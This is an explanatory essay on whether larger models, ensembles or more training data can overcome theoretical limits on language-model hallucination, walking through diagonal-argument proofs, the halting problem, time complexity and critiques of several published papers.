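# Can larger models, ensembles or more training data overcome the proven limits on hallucination?

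## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. They sometimes give false answers in the same fluent, assured tone as true ones, which is usually called hallucination. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* recounts how a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six nonexistent court cases. It is natural to hope that models will hallucinate less as they grow.

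*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function and proves that any such function must give wrong answers on some inputs, so hallucination will never disappear entirely. The paper then applies this result to three obvious remedies, which are larger models, ensembles of several models, and more training data.

They grant that scale helps. A model with more parameters can capture more complicated functions, and more training samples help to rule out wrong candidates. But they call both "futile" if the model cannot capture the function that gives the right answers. Their example is a model that runs in polynomial time, which limits how fast its number of computing steps can grow as the input gets longer. Adding attention layers produces a larger polynomial-time model. The extra layers may reduce or even remove its errors on tasks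 that can be solved in polynomial time. On a task that needs exponential time, they write, errors will remain "no matter how many layers or training data are added". They cover ensembles in two sentences without a separate proof, arguing that an ensemble is "essentially a single LLM" (large language model), so the same theorem applies to it.

The claim covers models that learn only from examples of inputs and correct outputs; Xu and colleagues exempt systems that draw on outside knowledge. Later writers make a broader claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, says hallucination reflects limits that "no (present) architecture, scale, or optimization can overcome". Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "hallucination" and "overcome" mean, and each word has more than one meaning in this literature.

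### A model as a function from strings to strings

To prove something about every model at once, Xu and colleagues look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A string is any finite sequence of tokens, which are the words, word fragments and characters that a model reads and writes. A model is then a function that maps each input string, such as a question, to an output string, such as an answer. Real chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, instead assume one fixed output per input, partly because a system meant to avoid errors has little reason for choosing at random among several answers when one is known to be good.

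A neural network computes the function. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* compares the network's layers to the floors of a tall building. The input enters at the bottom, each floor transforms it by arithmetic and passes the result up, and the top floor holds the output. Today's chatbots use a design called the transformer. Part of its arithmetic is attention, which combines each token with information from other tokens in the text. Parameters are the numbers in this arithmetic that training adjusts. Llama 2, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, has 70 billion of them.

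Training data is the text from which a model learns, typically trillions of tokens. In the proof, it is simplified to a stream of pairs, each consisting of an input and its correct output. Xu and colleagues set no limit on the number of pairs, as long as training eventually stops.

An ensemble uses a rule to combine the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model, into a single answer. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) sorts ensembles by when the combining happens. A system can pick the most suitable model before any of them answers, merge the models' partial outputs during generation, or combine their complete answers, for instance by majority vote.

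### Computable functions, and sets that a program can list

In the proof, a ground-truth function, written *f*, assigns the correct output to every input. A function is total computable if some program produces its output for every input after finitely many steps. Addition is total computable, but deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt is not, because no program can do it correctly for all programs.

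A trained model counts as a total computable function if it always eventually stops writing. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so it also covers a model a thousand times larger. Suzuki and colleagues drop the "large" from "large language model" because size plays no direct part in their argument. The ground-truth functions that the model gets wrong in the proof are also total computable, so the model fails on questions that some other program could answer. This is a stronger result than failure on questions that no program could answer.

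A set is computably enumerable if a program can list its members so that each appears after finitely many steps. The even numbers form such a set. So do all models with a polynomial time limit, because a program can pair every possible program with every such limit and add a clock that stops the program at the limit. The proof is a diagonal argument, which uses such a list to build a function that differs from every listed model on at least one input.

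### Polynomial and exponential growth

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A task needs exponential time if the number of steps required grows like 2ⁿ, doubling with each extra character of input.

| Input length *n* | *n*² | *n*³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
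| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 |

A machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish the 125,000 steps in about an eighth of a millisecond. It would need thirteen days for the number of steps in the last cell, and more than 36 years for the exponential task at *n* = 60.

In the top row, where *n* = 10, the cubic and the exponential are nearly equal, and a higher power such as *n*¹⁰ stays ahead of 2ⁿ until *n* reaches 59. The contrast between polynomial and exponential growth concerns what happens as inputs lengthen without end, so it does not imply that a polynomial-time model must fail at any particular length.

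The same arithmetic explains the remark about attention layers. Standard attention relates each token to the others, which takes on the order of *n*² steps for a text of *n* tokens. Ten such layers take about ten times *n*² steps and twenty take about twenty times *n*², so doubling the number of layers doubles the multiplier but leaves the power at two.

### Two senses of hallucination

Hallucination in the everyday sense, or factual hallucination, is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition: "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond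 only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

A formal hallucination is any mismatch between a model's output and the ground-truth function, whatever its cause. Xu and colleagues asked models to list every string of a given length that uses only the letters a and b. There are 2⁷ = 128 such strings of length seven. A list with only 127 of them is a formal hallucination because it differs from the correct output, even though it contains nothing false and is unlikely to deceive anyone the way an invented court case does.

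They ran this test between December 2023 and May 2024 on five models that are now old, two from Meta's Llama family and three from OpenAI, and instructed them to answer directly without writing a script. Each model had three tries at each length and passed if any try produced a complete list, even with duplicates. All five failed at length seven, although a full answer takes up only 896 characters (not counting separators), well within the length of text each could handle. The theory does not predict failure at length seven in particular. The time needed to list the strings grows exponentially with their length, but there are only 128 strings of length seven, so the failure must be partly due to other weaknesses of the models.

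The definition in the paper is more particular than "any mismatch". Write *h*⁽ⁱ⁾ for model *h* after training on *i* samples. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if

∀*i* ∃*s*: *h*⁽ⁱ⁾(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*),

that is, if at every stage of training there is still at least one string *s* that it gets wrong. One stubborn string is enough, even if the model is right about everything else. The definition also takes in every finite amount of training data from the start, which is part of why more data offers no way around the theorem.

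Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output per input. Because ordinary questions have many good answers, Suzuki and colleagues instead use a set of acceptable outputs for each input. They call their definition "not semantic but rather formal", and any output outside the set counts as an error, even if it sounds plausible.

The invented birthday is an error in both senses, if the ground-truth function gives the real date. But retrieving a stored birthday takes hardly any computation, so a theorem about exponential time cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing power. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to give much insight into why specific fabrications happen.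 He noted that models also hallucinate on simple requests. Any argument that uses the proof to explain the fake court cases therefore needs a further step.

### Three meanings of "overcome"

On the most demanding reading, the question is whether a model can avoid errors on every input, whatever the ground truth. Xu and colleagues call this the fundamental question. They ask whether there is a fixed training procedure such that, for every ground-truth function *f*, the model reaches some stage *i* at which *h*⁽ⁱ⁾(*s*) = *f*(*s*) for all strings *s*. By this standard, a single wrong answer to a string that nobody will ever type counts against a model as much as a wrong drug dose.

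Someone building a system for one purpose will more likely ask for no errors on a given task. The function, such as addition or returning the fifth character of a string, is fixed before anyone chooses the model, and the question is whether some model can get every instance right. This order matters because in the fundamental question the ground truth may be whatever function the model at hand gets wrong, whereas an engineer with a fixed task can look for a model that suits it.

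Most users would settle for a low error rate, meaning a small share of all questions answered wrongly. This rate depends on which questions people ask and how often, which the definition of Xu and colleagues leaves out. In an appendix, they distinguish a guarantee of at most some small error rate from a guarantee of no errors, and explain that only the second answers their question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses rates throughout, and defines a model's error rate as the probability that a text it generates belongs to the set of errors.

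An error rate is also different from a lack of accuracy, because a model can abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors.

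Two hypothetical programs show how the answers can differ. The first adds whole numbers correctly up to a hundred digits and gets every longer sum wrong. It fails on infinitely many inputs, and it fails at addition as a task, yet a shopkeeper could use it for a lifetime without seeing a mistake. The second adds numbers of any length correctly but answers every other request with nonsense. It succeeds completely at addition, but its error rate on questions about birthdays is close to 100%.

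Some of the published disagreement arises because people are addressing different questions. OpenAI lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Suzuki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and prove a somewhat stronger version of it, but argue that good enough training can make the probability of an error as small as one likes. Xu and colleagues asked whether any error remains on any input.

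## The proof that every computable model makes errors

Xu and colleagues answer their question with a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small table can show the main idea.

### Three models and three inputs

Suppose there are only three models, *h*₀, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and only three questions, *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each with a number as its answer. The table shows the models' answers, with the diagonal in bold.

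| | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *h*₀ | **4** | 3 | 10 |
| *h*₁ | 5 | **2** | 10 |
| *h*₂ | 5 | 3 | **9** |
| Truth *f* | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Adding one to each number on the diagonal gives the last row, which is the ground-truth function, or the truth for short. The correct answer to *s*₀ is 5 because *h*₀ answers 4, and to *s*₁ it is 3 because *h*₁ answers 2. Each model is therefore wrong on the question that shares its number. The other entries aren't used to construct the truth. In this table they happen to match it, so each model gets two of the three questions right, but the construction guarantees only one error per model.

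A fourth model that answered 5, 3 and 10 would make no errors, because the truth was constructed to contradict only the other three models. One could add a fourth question and define its true answer to differ from the fourth model's.

### From a short table to an endless list

The full proof uses a table that is infinite in both directions. Its columns are all possible input strings, which a program can list from the shortest upwards. Its rows come from a computably enumerable set of models. Since training changes a model, Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every stage of its training. The *i*-th model after *j* training samples goes into row

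*k* = (*i* + *j*)(*i* + *j* + 1)/2 + *j*.

The table thus begins with model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one sample, model 2 untrained, model 1 after one sample, and so on, and every model at every stage has a row somewhere. Write *g*ₖ for the trained model in row *k*. The truth is then

*f*(*s*ₖ) = Δ(*g*ₖ(*s*ₖ)),

where Δ is any computable rule that turns a string into a different string. Xu and colleagues suggest taking the next string in the list.

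The construction avoids circularity, even though the training samples contain correct answers and those answers depend on the trained models. The formula for *k* makes *k* at least as large as *j*, so the model in row *k* was trained on at most the samples for *s*₀ to *s*ₖ₋₁. The construction fixes the correct answers for those samples before it reaches row *k*.

The truth is also computable. To find *f*(*s*ₖ), a program runs the list as far as row *k*, runs the model in that row on *s*ₖ, and changes the output once the model stops. This proves Theorem 1, which states that for every computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable truth that every model in the set, at every stage of training, gets wrong on at least one input. All models with a polynomial time limit form such a set, and according to Xu and colleagues it includes every large language model proposed so far. There is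 therefore a single truth that all of these models get wrong somewhere, however many parameters they have and however many samples they are trained on.

To guarantee more than a single, easily dismissed error per model, Xu and colleagues change the rule for Theorem 2 so that the correct answer at input *i* differs from the outputs of all models in rows 0 to *i*, not just the one in row *i*. In the small table, we can do this by adding one to the largest of these outputs, which makes the correct answers 5, 4 and 11. Now *h*₀ is wrong on all three questions and *h*₁ is wrong on *s*₁ and *s*₂. The rule guarantees only one error for *h*₂ in this table, on *s*₂, but *h*₂ also happens to get *s*₁ wrong.

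In the infinite table, the rule always has a string left to choose, because it must avoid only finitely many outputs at each input. The model in row *k* is therefore wrong on *s*ₖ and every later input, so it can be right on at most the *k* inputs before *s*ₖ. This result is stronger than Theorem 2, which states only that each model makes infinitely many errors. The theorem does not cover how likely anyone is to type the inputs on which a model must be wrong.

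This rule does not work for yes-or-no questions, because the first few models may already have given both answers. A truth for such questions has to contradict each model repeatedly, on different inputs. It can contradict one model per input, in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, and so on.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attempts something similar in its own Theorem 2, with a truth that flips the output of one chosen model at each input. As of January 2026, the text gives the number of the model chosen at input *k* as "*k* mod (*k*+1)", the remainder on dividing *k* by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the construction is the ordinary diagonal again and guarantees only one error per model, not the infinitely many stated in the theorem. The theorem is true, and replacing the formula with the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, … repairs the proof.

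### One truth for all models, or one for each

Theorem 1 does not cover all computable models at once, because no program can list them. A program can list every possible program text, but it cannot pick out exactly those that stop on every input. If it could, the diagonal rule would turn its list into a total computable function that differs from every total computable function, including itself, which is impossible. In its proof of Theorem 1, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* starts from a list of all computable models and wrongly calls the list computable. The models are countable, meaning that they can be matched with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but no program can do the matching. The error does not affect the theorem as stated, which concerns only sets that a program can list.

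Xu and colleagues avoid this obstacle by considering models one at a time. A single model forms a list with one entry, so Theorems 1 and 2 apply to it. This gives Theorem 3, which states that for every computable model there is a computable truth on which it errs at every stage of training, and also one on which it errs on infinitely many inputs. Theorem 4 gives a concrete example, a way of ordering strings. As they point out in a footnote, the truth now differs from model to model.

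Suzuki and colleagues prove in their Theorem 8 that there is a single truth on which every computable model makes errors. They put all computable models into a sequence and define the correct answer to the *i*-th input as the first string that none of the first *i* models gives. This is the construction of Theorem 2, except that no program can produce the sequence. No program can compute the truth either, because such a program would be a computable model that makes no errors on it.

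| Theorem | Models that err | Truth | Can a program compute the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, Xu and colleagues | every model on a computable list | one for the whole list | yes |
| 3, Xu and colleagues | every computable model | a separate one for each model | yes |
| 8, Suzuki and colleagues | every computable model | one for all models | no |

With *h* for a computable model and *f* for a truth, Theorem 3 has the form ∀*h* ∃*f* (every model fails on some truth) and Theorem 8 has the form ∃*f* ∀*h* (every model fails on the same truth). Whether scaling can help depends on this order. In Theorem 3, the truth on which a model fails is computable, so some other model, perhaps a larger one, gets it entirely right. That second model fails on a different truth, which a third model can compute, and so on. A developer can therefore remove any one of these failures by changing the model,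 but no model succeeds on every truth.

By Theorem 1, if every enlarged version of a model stays on the same computable list, there is a single ground truth on which all of them make errors. Only a change that takes the model off that list can help.

None of these theorems produces a question that every model gets wrong. For any question with a correct answer, there is a trivial model that gives that answer to every question, and for any finite set of questions, there is a model that looks up the answers in a table. Many models in the sequence are certain to fail on a question far along the list in Theorem 8, but their number is always finite, and some later models answer it correctly.

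*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the diagonal argument with a misleading example, the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." A model given this request has no correct output, whereas every question in the proof has a correct answer that the model could have given and that some other model does give.

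### What a single model can learn without error

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues add a positive result "in defence for LLMs". By their Theorem E3, for every computably enumerable set of total computable functions, some model can learn any function in the set without error from a finite number of samples. They adapt the theorem from learning theory work of around 1970, including a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold.

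One learner that does this keeps the list of candidate functions and always uses the first candidate that agrees with all the samples so far. Suppose the list is *n* + 2, 2*n*, *n*², and the true function is 2*n*. The sample "2 gives 4" fits all three candidates, so the learner uses *n* + 2. The sample "3 gives 6" rules out *n* + 2, which would give 5, so the learner moves on to 2*n* and stays there. This also works on an infinite list, because only finitely many wrong candidates come before the right one, and the learner rejects each when it receives an input on which that candidate differs from the true function. However, the number of samples needed depends on the true function and may be enormous, and the learner cannot determine from the samples whether it has reached the right function.

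This does not conflict with Theorem 3. The learner is itself a computable model, so it makes errors on some truth, but that truth is not on its list.

In the other direction, Theorem E2 limits the truths that any given model can learn without error to a set that a program can list. The program goes through every possible finite set of training samples. For each one, it lists the function that returns the given answer on the sampled inputs and the trained model's output on all others. Any truth that the model learns without error must be among these functions.

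Together, the two theorems show that one training procedure can master a family of tasks if and only if a program can list a set of total computable functions that contains the family. The family of tasks solvable in polynomial time meets this condition, and so does the family solvable in exponential time. The family of all total computable functions does not, which rules out a perfect general problem solver.

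Models have also failed on many easy tasks that are learnable in theory. Xu and colleagues tested the five old models from their listing experiment on returning a particular character of a string. They gave each model five examples with strings of 16 characters and then tested it on five new strings, with three attempts allowed. The models did well at returning the first character, but Llama 2 could not return the second, and none of the five could return the fifth once the strings had 256 characters or more. Since E3 shows that this task is learnable, the impossibility theorem cannot explain these failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models fell short of what they could do in theory.

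### The halting problem

All the truths so far are artificial, built only to contradict some list of models. The halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, provides one that nobody designed for that purpose. Alan Turing proved in 1936, again by a kind of diagonal argument, that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose some program *D* could. Then one could write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P*'s own text and does the opposite of what *D* predicts. *P* runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if it is "runs forever", so *D* is wrong about *P*.

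Theorem 3 of *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that any computable model that answers halting questions with yes or no makes infinitely many errors. The proof is by contradiction. If a model made only finitely many errors, a program could store the correct answers to the questions it gets wrong in a table, check the table first, and use the model for everything else. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

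Shi and colleagues extend this to models that choose their answers at random. If a model gave the correct answer with a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs, one could compute its probabilities, choose the more likely answer each time, and again use a table for the exceptions.

As in Theorem 8, a single truth that no program can compute makes every computable model give some wrong answers, but there is no single question that they all get wrong. For any program, either a model that always answers "stops" or one that always answers "runs forever" is right. Turing's result rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual cases are easy. For example, a model can reliably say that a loop ending after it counts to ten will terminate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* nevertheless counts "Will this loop terminate?" among the everyday questions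 to which the impossibility extends.

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024) uses the halting problem differently, applying it to the model's own operation. According to the paper, a language model cannot determine in advance where it will stop generating, so it might produce any sequence of tokens, and no training can rule out false statements. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also presents as established that a model cannot predict how many tokens it will generate.

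This argument is much weaker. Xu and colleagues note that, in practice, generation ends when the model produces a stopping token or reaches a fixed number of steps. With a step limit, the model always stops, and anyone can find out where by running it. A program also does not have to predict its own output to be correct, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly without predicting its answers.

The paper also tries to prove that reliable retrieval of a fact is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle it in every case. The proof assumes a program that can determine whether a machine accepts *only* a given string, where accepting means ending with the answer yes, and uses it to determine whether a machine accepts the string at all. This step fails for a machine that accepts every string, because that machine accepts the given string along with others.

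One can repair the proof by first building a second machine that runs the original machine on the given string and rejects all others. The repaired proof shows only that no program can check every possible machine for correct retrieval, so a particular model might still retrieve every fact correctly. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly interprets the argument as being about detecting hallucinations, or the "practical impossibility of real-time, exhaustive fact-checking".

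### From the formal world to real questions

The theorems of Xu and colleagues are sound given their definitions, but whether they apply to real chatbots depends on several premises, starting with the rule that each input has exactly one correct output. Suppose the list of strings is alphabetical within each length, and a model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. If this question falls on the diagonal, the correct answer is defined as the next string in the list, "Parit". "Paris" then formally counts as a hallucination, even though it is the right answer in the everyday sense and "Parit" is a misspelling.

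Theorem 8 holds even under the looser definition of Suzuki and colleagues, which allows a set of acceptable outputs for each input. But their proof uses a ground truth with only one acceptable output per input, so it does not show that models must fail on questions with many good answers.

Shi and colleagues go to the other extreme and accept every output except the model's most probable one. A model that always gives its most probable answer still errs at least once. For a model that samples its answers, the proof guarantees only that the probability of an error is at least 1/|𝒴|, where |𝒴| is the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers 1,000 tokens long, that is about one in 10⁴⁵⁰⁵, and if answers can be of any length, the bound falls to zero. A model that strongly favours one answer would err far more often than the bound requires, since it would usually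 give the one wrong answer. The diagonal argument therefore still holds when a question has a set of acceptable answers and when the model answers probabilistically, but the error it guarantees may be too rare to matter.

Allowing more than one acceptable output also defeats an argument based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns statements that a system of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* argues that such statements will always exist, "inevitably leading to hallucinations". Suzuki and colleagues discuss one example, the continuum hypothesis, which is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If someone asks whether it is true, a model can correctly reply that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove it, and nothing prevents a model from learning that reply.

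The most doubtful step is the one from the theorems to the real world. Xu and colleagues reason that "the formal world is a part of the real world" and that real models are among the total computable ones, so hallucination is inevitable in reality too. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the claim about real models, describing it as "directly extending the theoretical inevitability to practical applications". That claim is reasonable. If a real model always stops and gives a fixed output for each input, Theorem 3 applies to it, and there is some ground truth on which it errs. But this shows that the model will tell people falsehoods only if the answers in that ground truth are the ones that are actually correct, which the proof does not establish.

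Suzuki and colleagues doubt that the theorem matters in practice, but they give a reason for taking such constructed truths seriously. They argue that theory should consider the worst case because nobody will ever know the full map from questions to acceptable answers. They also refuse to assume that the real map is computable. This is a fair defence of the method, since we cannot simply assume that the real map is harmless, but it shows only that a harmful one is possible.

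For every computable model, a self-referential program provides at least one factual question that the model cannot answer correctly. A program can be written to contain its own text and a copy of the model. The program runs the model on the question "Does this program print yes or no?", followed by the program's text. If the model answers "yes", the program prints "no", and in every other case it prints "yes". What a program prints is an ordinary fact, so if the model answers "yes" or "no", its answer is false in the everyday sense. Halting questions also lead to errors in this everyday sense, since whether a program stops is a matter of fact too.

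The self-referential question is too long to put to a model such as Llama 2, because the program's text has to include the model's 70 billion parameters and Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens. Xu and colleagues set such limits aside and treat a model as a function on strings of every length. They argue that their idealised models are more powerful than real ones, so real ones can hardly do better. That is right for any given ground truth. But once input length is capped, the number of possible inputs is finite, and all the errors that Theorem 2 guarantees may lie beyond the cap. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a table of stored answers that is right about every question that fits. Such a table would be too large to build, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it would need about 10¹⁸⁴⁵³ entries for the inputs of exactly 4,096 tokens.

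## Adding layers, parameters and reasoning steps

Theorem 1 implies that no polynomial-time model, however large, is right about everything, but its proof uses a ground truth constructed only to contradict the models on a list. Xu and colleagues use a separate argument about running time to conclude that extra layers cannot remove errors on an exponential-time task. This argument is more relevant to real models because it applies to tasks that people recognise, such as logic puzzles.

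### The argument from running time

A trained model can perform only a limited number of steps on an input of a given length. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) says that one pass through a transformer takes on the order of *L*·*H*·*d*·*N*² operations for *N* tokens. *L* is the number of layers, *H* is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel in a layer), and *d* is the width (how many numbers represent each token). Each pass produces one new token, so if the model writes at most a polynomial number of tokens, the whole answer takes polynomial time.

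The argument then needs tasks that no program can do in polynomial time. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, proves that such tasks exist. Roughly, it states that programs with substantially more time can solve more problems. The proof is another diagonal argument, with a limit on the number of steps. It uses a program *Q* whose input is the text of some program *P*, plus enough filler to bring the input to length *n*. *Q* runs *P* on this same input for up to 2ⁿ steps, and if *P* answers yes or no in that time, *Q* gives the opposite answer. If *P* runs in polynomial time, 2ⁿ steps are enough for it to finish when the filler is long enough, so *P* and *Q* disagree on that input. So no polynomial-time program gives the same answers as *Q* on every input, although *Q* itself needs little more than 2ⁿ steps.

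A larger model is still subject to this limit, because extra layers, heads or width only multiply the computation in a pass. Going from 32 to 80 layers, for example, multiplies it by 2.5, and the larger model's output still differs from *Q*'s on some input.

This argument is valid, but the theorem guarantees only that hard problems exist. Showing that a particular task is one of them requires a separate proof, and for many famous tasks nobody has found such a proof. Xu and colleagues list several tasks on which they expect polynomial-time models to fail.

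| Task | Why polynomial time is too short | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet | the answer has 2ⁿ entries | none |
| Decide statements about whole numbers that use only addition and order (Presburger arithmetic) | every method needs at least 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant *c* | none |
| Decide whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a given total | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
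| Decide whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables makes a logical formula true | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, and a polynomial-time method for any one of these many problems would yield polynomial-time methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Only the top two rows are certain, and the top row is difficult only because of the amount of writing.

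### Counting operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, derive a specific limit from the general argument. They calculate that a model performs about *N*²·*d* operations on *N* tokens, whatever the tokens are, and argue that it cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more. According to their main theorem, a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*. They apply the limit to single models and grant that several working together can do more. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident without carrying out the task correctly, so even if the theorem held, it would not guarantee a wrong answer.

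One of their examples is multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain both tables, which takes at least 2*n*² tokens, so *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴ and always exceeds *n*³. With *n* = 100, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, *N*² is at least 400 million, and the task needs one million multiplications. They mistakenly measure the task by *n* and the model by *N*, while the hierarchy theorem compares running times for the same input length. Measured by *N*, the schoolbook method takes fewer than *N*¹·⁵ multiplications. The same correction applies to their example of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, if the prompt gives a distance for every pair.

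They add that a model cannot multiply matrices whose dimensions exceed its vocabulary size, the number of different tokens it can choose from, but that number does not determine how many multiplications it performs. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each such matrix would have more than a billion entries, a thousand times as many as a million-token context window could hold.

Their own measurement differs greatly from the formula. They counted 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. With the model's width of 3,072, *N*²·*d* gives only about 888,000, which is too low by a factor of more than 100,000. A much better estimate is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. For 3.21 billion parameters and 17 tokens, that gives 1.09 × 10¹¹ operations, which matches the count. The *N*² term becomes the larger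 one only for prompts of tens of thousands of tokens. Because the formula has no term for the number of parameters, it hides how much computation a larger model adds. A model with 70 billion parameters would perform more than twenty times as many operations on the same 17 tokens.

One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They write that verifying that a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing it with all 19!/2 possible routes, or about 10¹⁷. Only the crudest method needs that many comparisons. The Held–Karp method gives the exact answer in about *n*²·2ⁿ steps, or about 4 × 10⁸ for 20 cities. It works out the shortest path through each small group of cities and reuses the results for larger groups, so it never examines most routes separately. Xu and colleagues describe a similar gap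 between methods for computing Fibonacci numbers, where plain recursion takes exponential time and a method that stores earlier results takes linear time.

A prompt that lists the 190 distances between 20 cities might take 600 tokens. By the estimate above, the small Llama model performs almost 4 × 10¹² operations on it in a single pass, about 9,000 times as many as Held–Karp needs. The model may still fail to find the route in one pass, because it cannot perform its operations in whatever order the method requires, but the count is no evidence that it has too few operations. With 60 cities, Held–Karp would need about 4 × 10²¹ steps, far more than the model performs in one pass. However, nobody has proved that every method for this problem takes exponential time.

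Sikka and Sikka also conclude that an AI agent cannot, in general, check another agent's solution to such a task, because the check would take at least as long as the task itself. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check a claimed product *C* of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*, one can choose a random column *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, rather than the *n*³ needed to compute the product by the standard method. A wrong product passes with probability at most one half, so fewer than one wrong product in a million would pass twenty independent checks.

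### One model, or a larger model for longer inputs

The running-time argument concerns a single model that receives ever longer inputs, but developers can build a larger model when their customers' inputs get longer. Suppose a task takes 2ⁿ operations for an input of n symbols, and a company doubles the operations of its model each time the inputs grow by one symbol. Every model in this series fails on inputs longer than those it was built for, so the theorem holds for each one, but every input can be handled by a large enough model in the series. Errors remain "no matter how many layers" if the company fixes the number of layers first and the inputs can then be any length, but not if it knows the maximum length in advance. The company still can't keep enlarging its model indefinitely, because thirty extra symbols multiply the operations required by about a billion.

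A fixed context window sets such a maximum length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, call unlimited input length a "useful abstraction" and note that real windows have a fixed size, such as 256,000 tokens. Within such a window, a large enough table could store a correct answer to every prompt, so the claim that errors must remain at every possible size is false. But the table is impractical, because even prompts of 300 binary symbols would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

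A counting argument shows that errors can be unavoidable for a model of a given size, even on short inputs. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each has about 1.1 × 10¹² bits, so with a fixed architecture it can compute at most 2 to the power 1.1 × 10¹² different functions. There are 2.2 × 10¹² possible inputs of 41 binary symbols, and 2 to the power 2.2 × 10¹² ways of answering yes or no to all of them. No setting of the parameters can compute most of these functions. Doubling the number of parameters raises the input length at which this limit applies by only one symbol. However, nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of answers, whereas useful tasks such as addition have short rules. For such tasks, how a transformer arranges its operations matters more than how many parameters it has.

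### Why a single layer cannot look up two facts in a row

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies questions that combine two facts. For example, a model got the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father wrong even though the prompt named the father and gave his date of birth. Such an error is a hallucination in the everyday sense, so a proof about these questions would be closer to the errors users see than a proof about exponential-time tasks.

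In the formal version, the prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people, then the profession of each of the *n* mothers, and ends with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" A model with one layer has to look up both facts at once. At the token for John, attention can find the sentence that names Helen as his mother, but the same layer cannot use this result to find the sentence about Helen's profession. Information about all *n* professions must therefore pass through the summary that attention produces.

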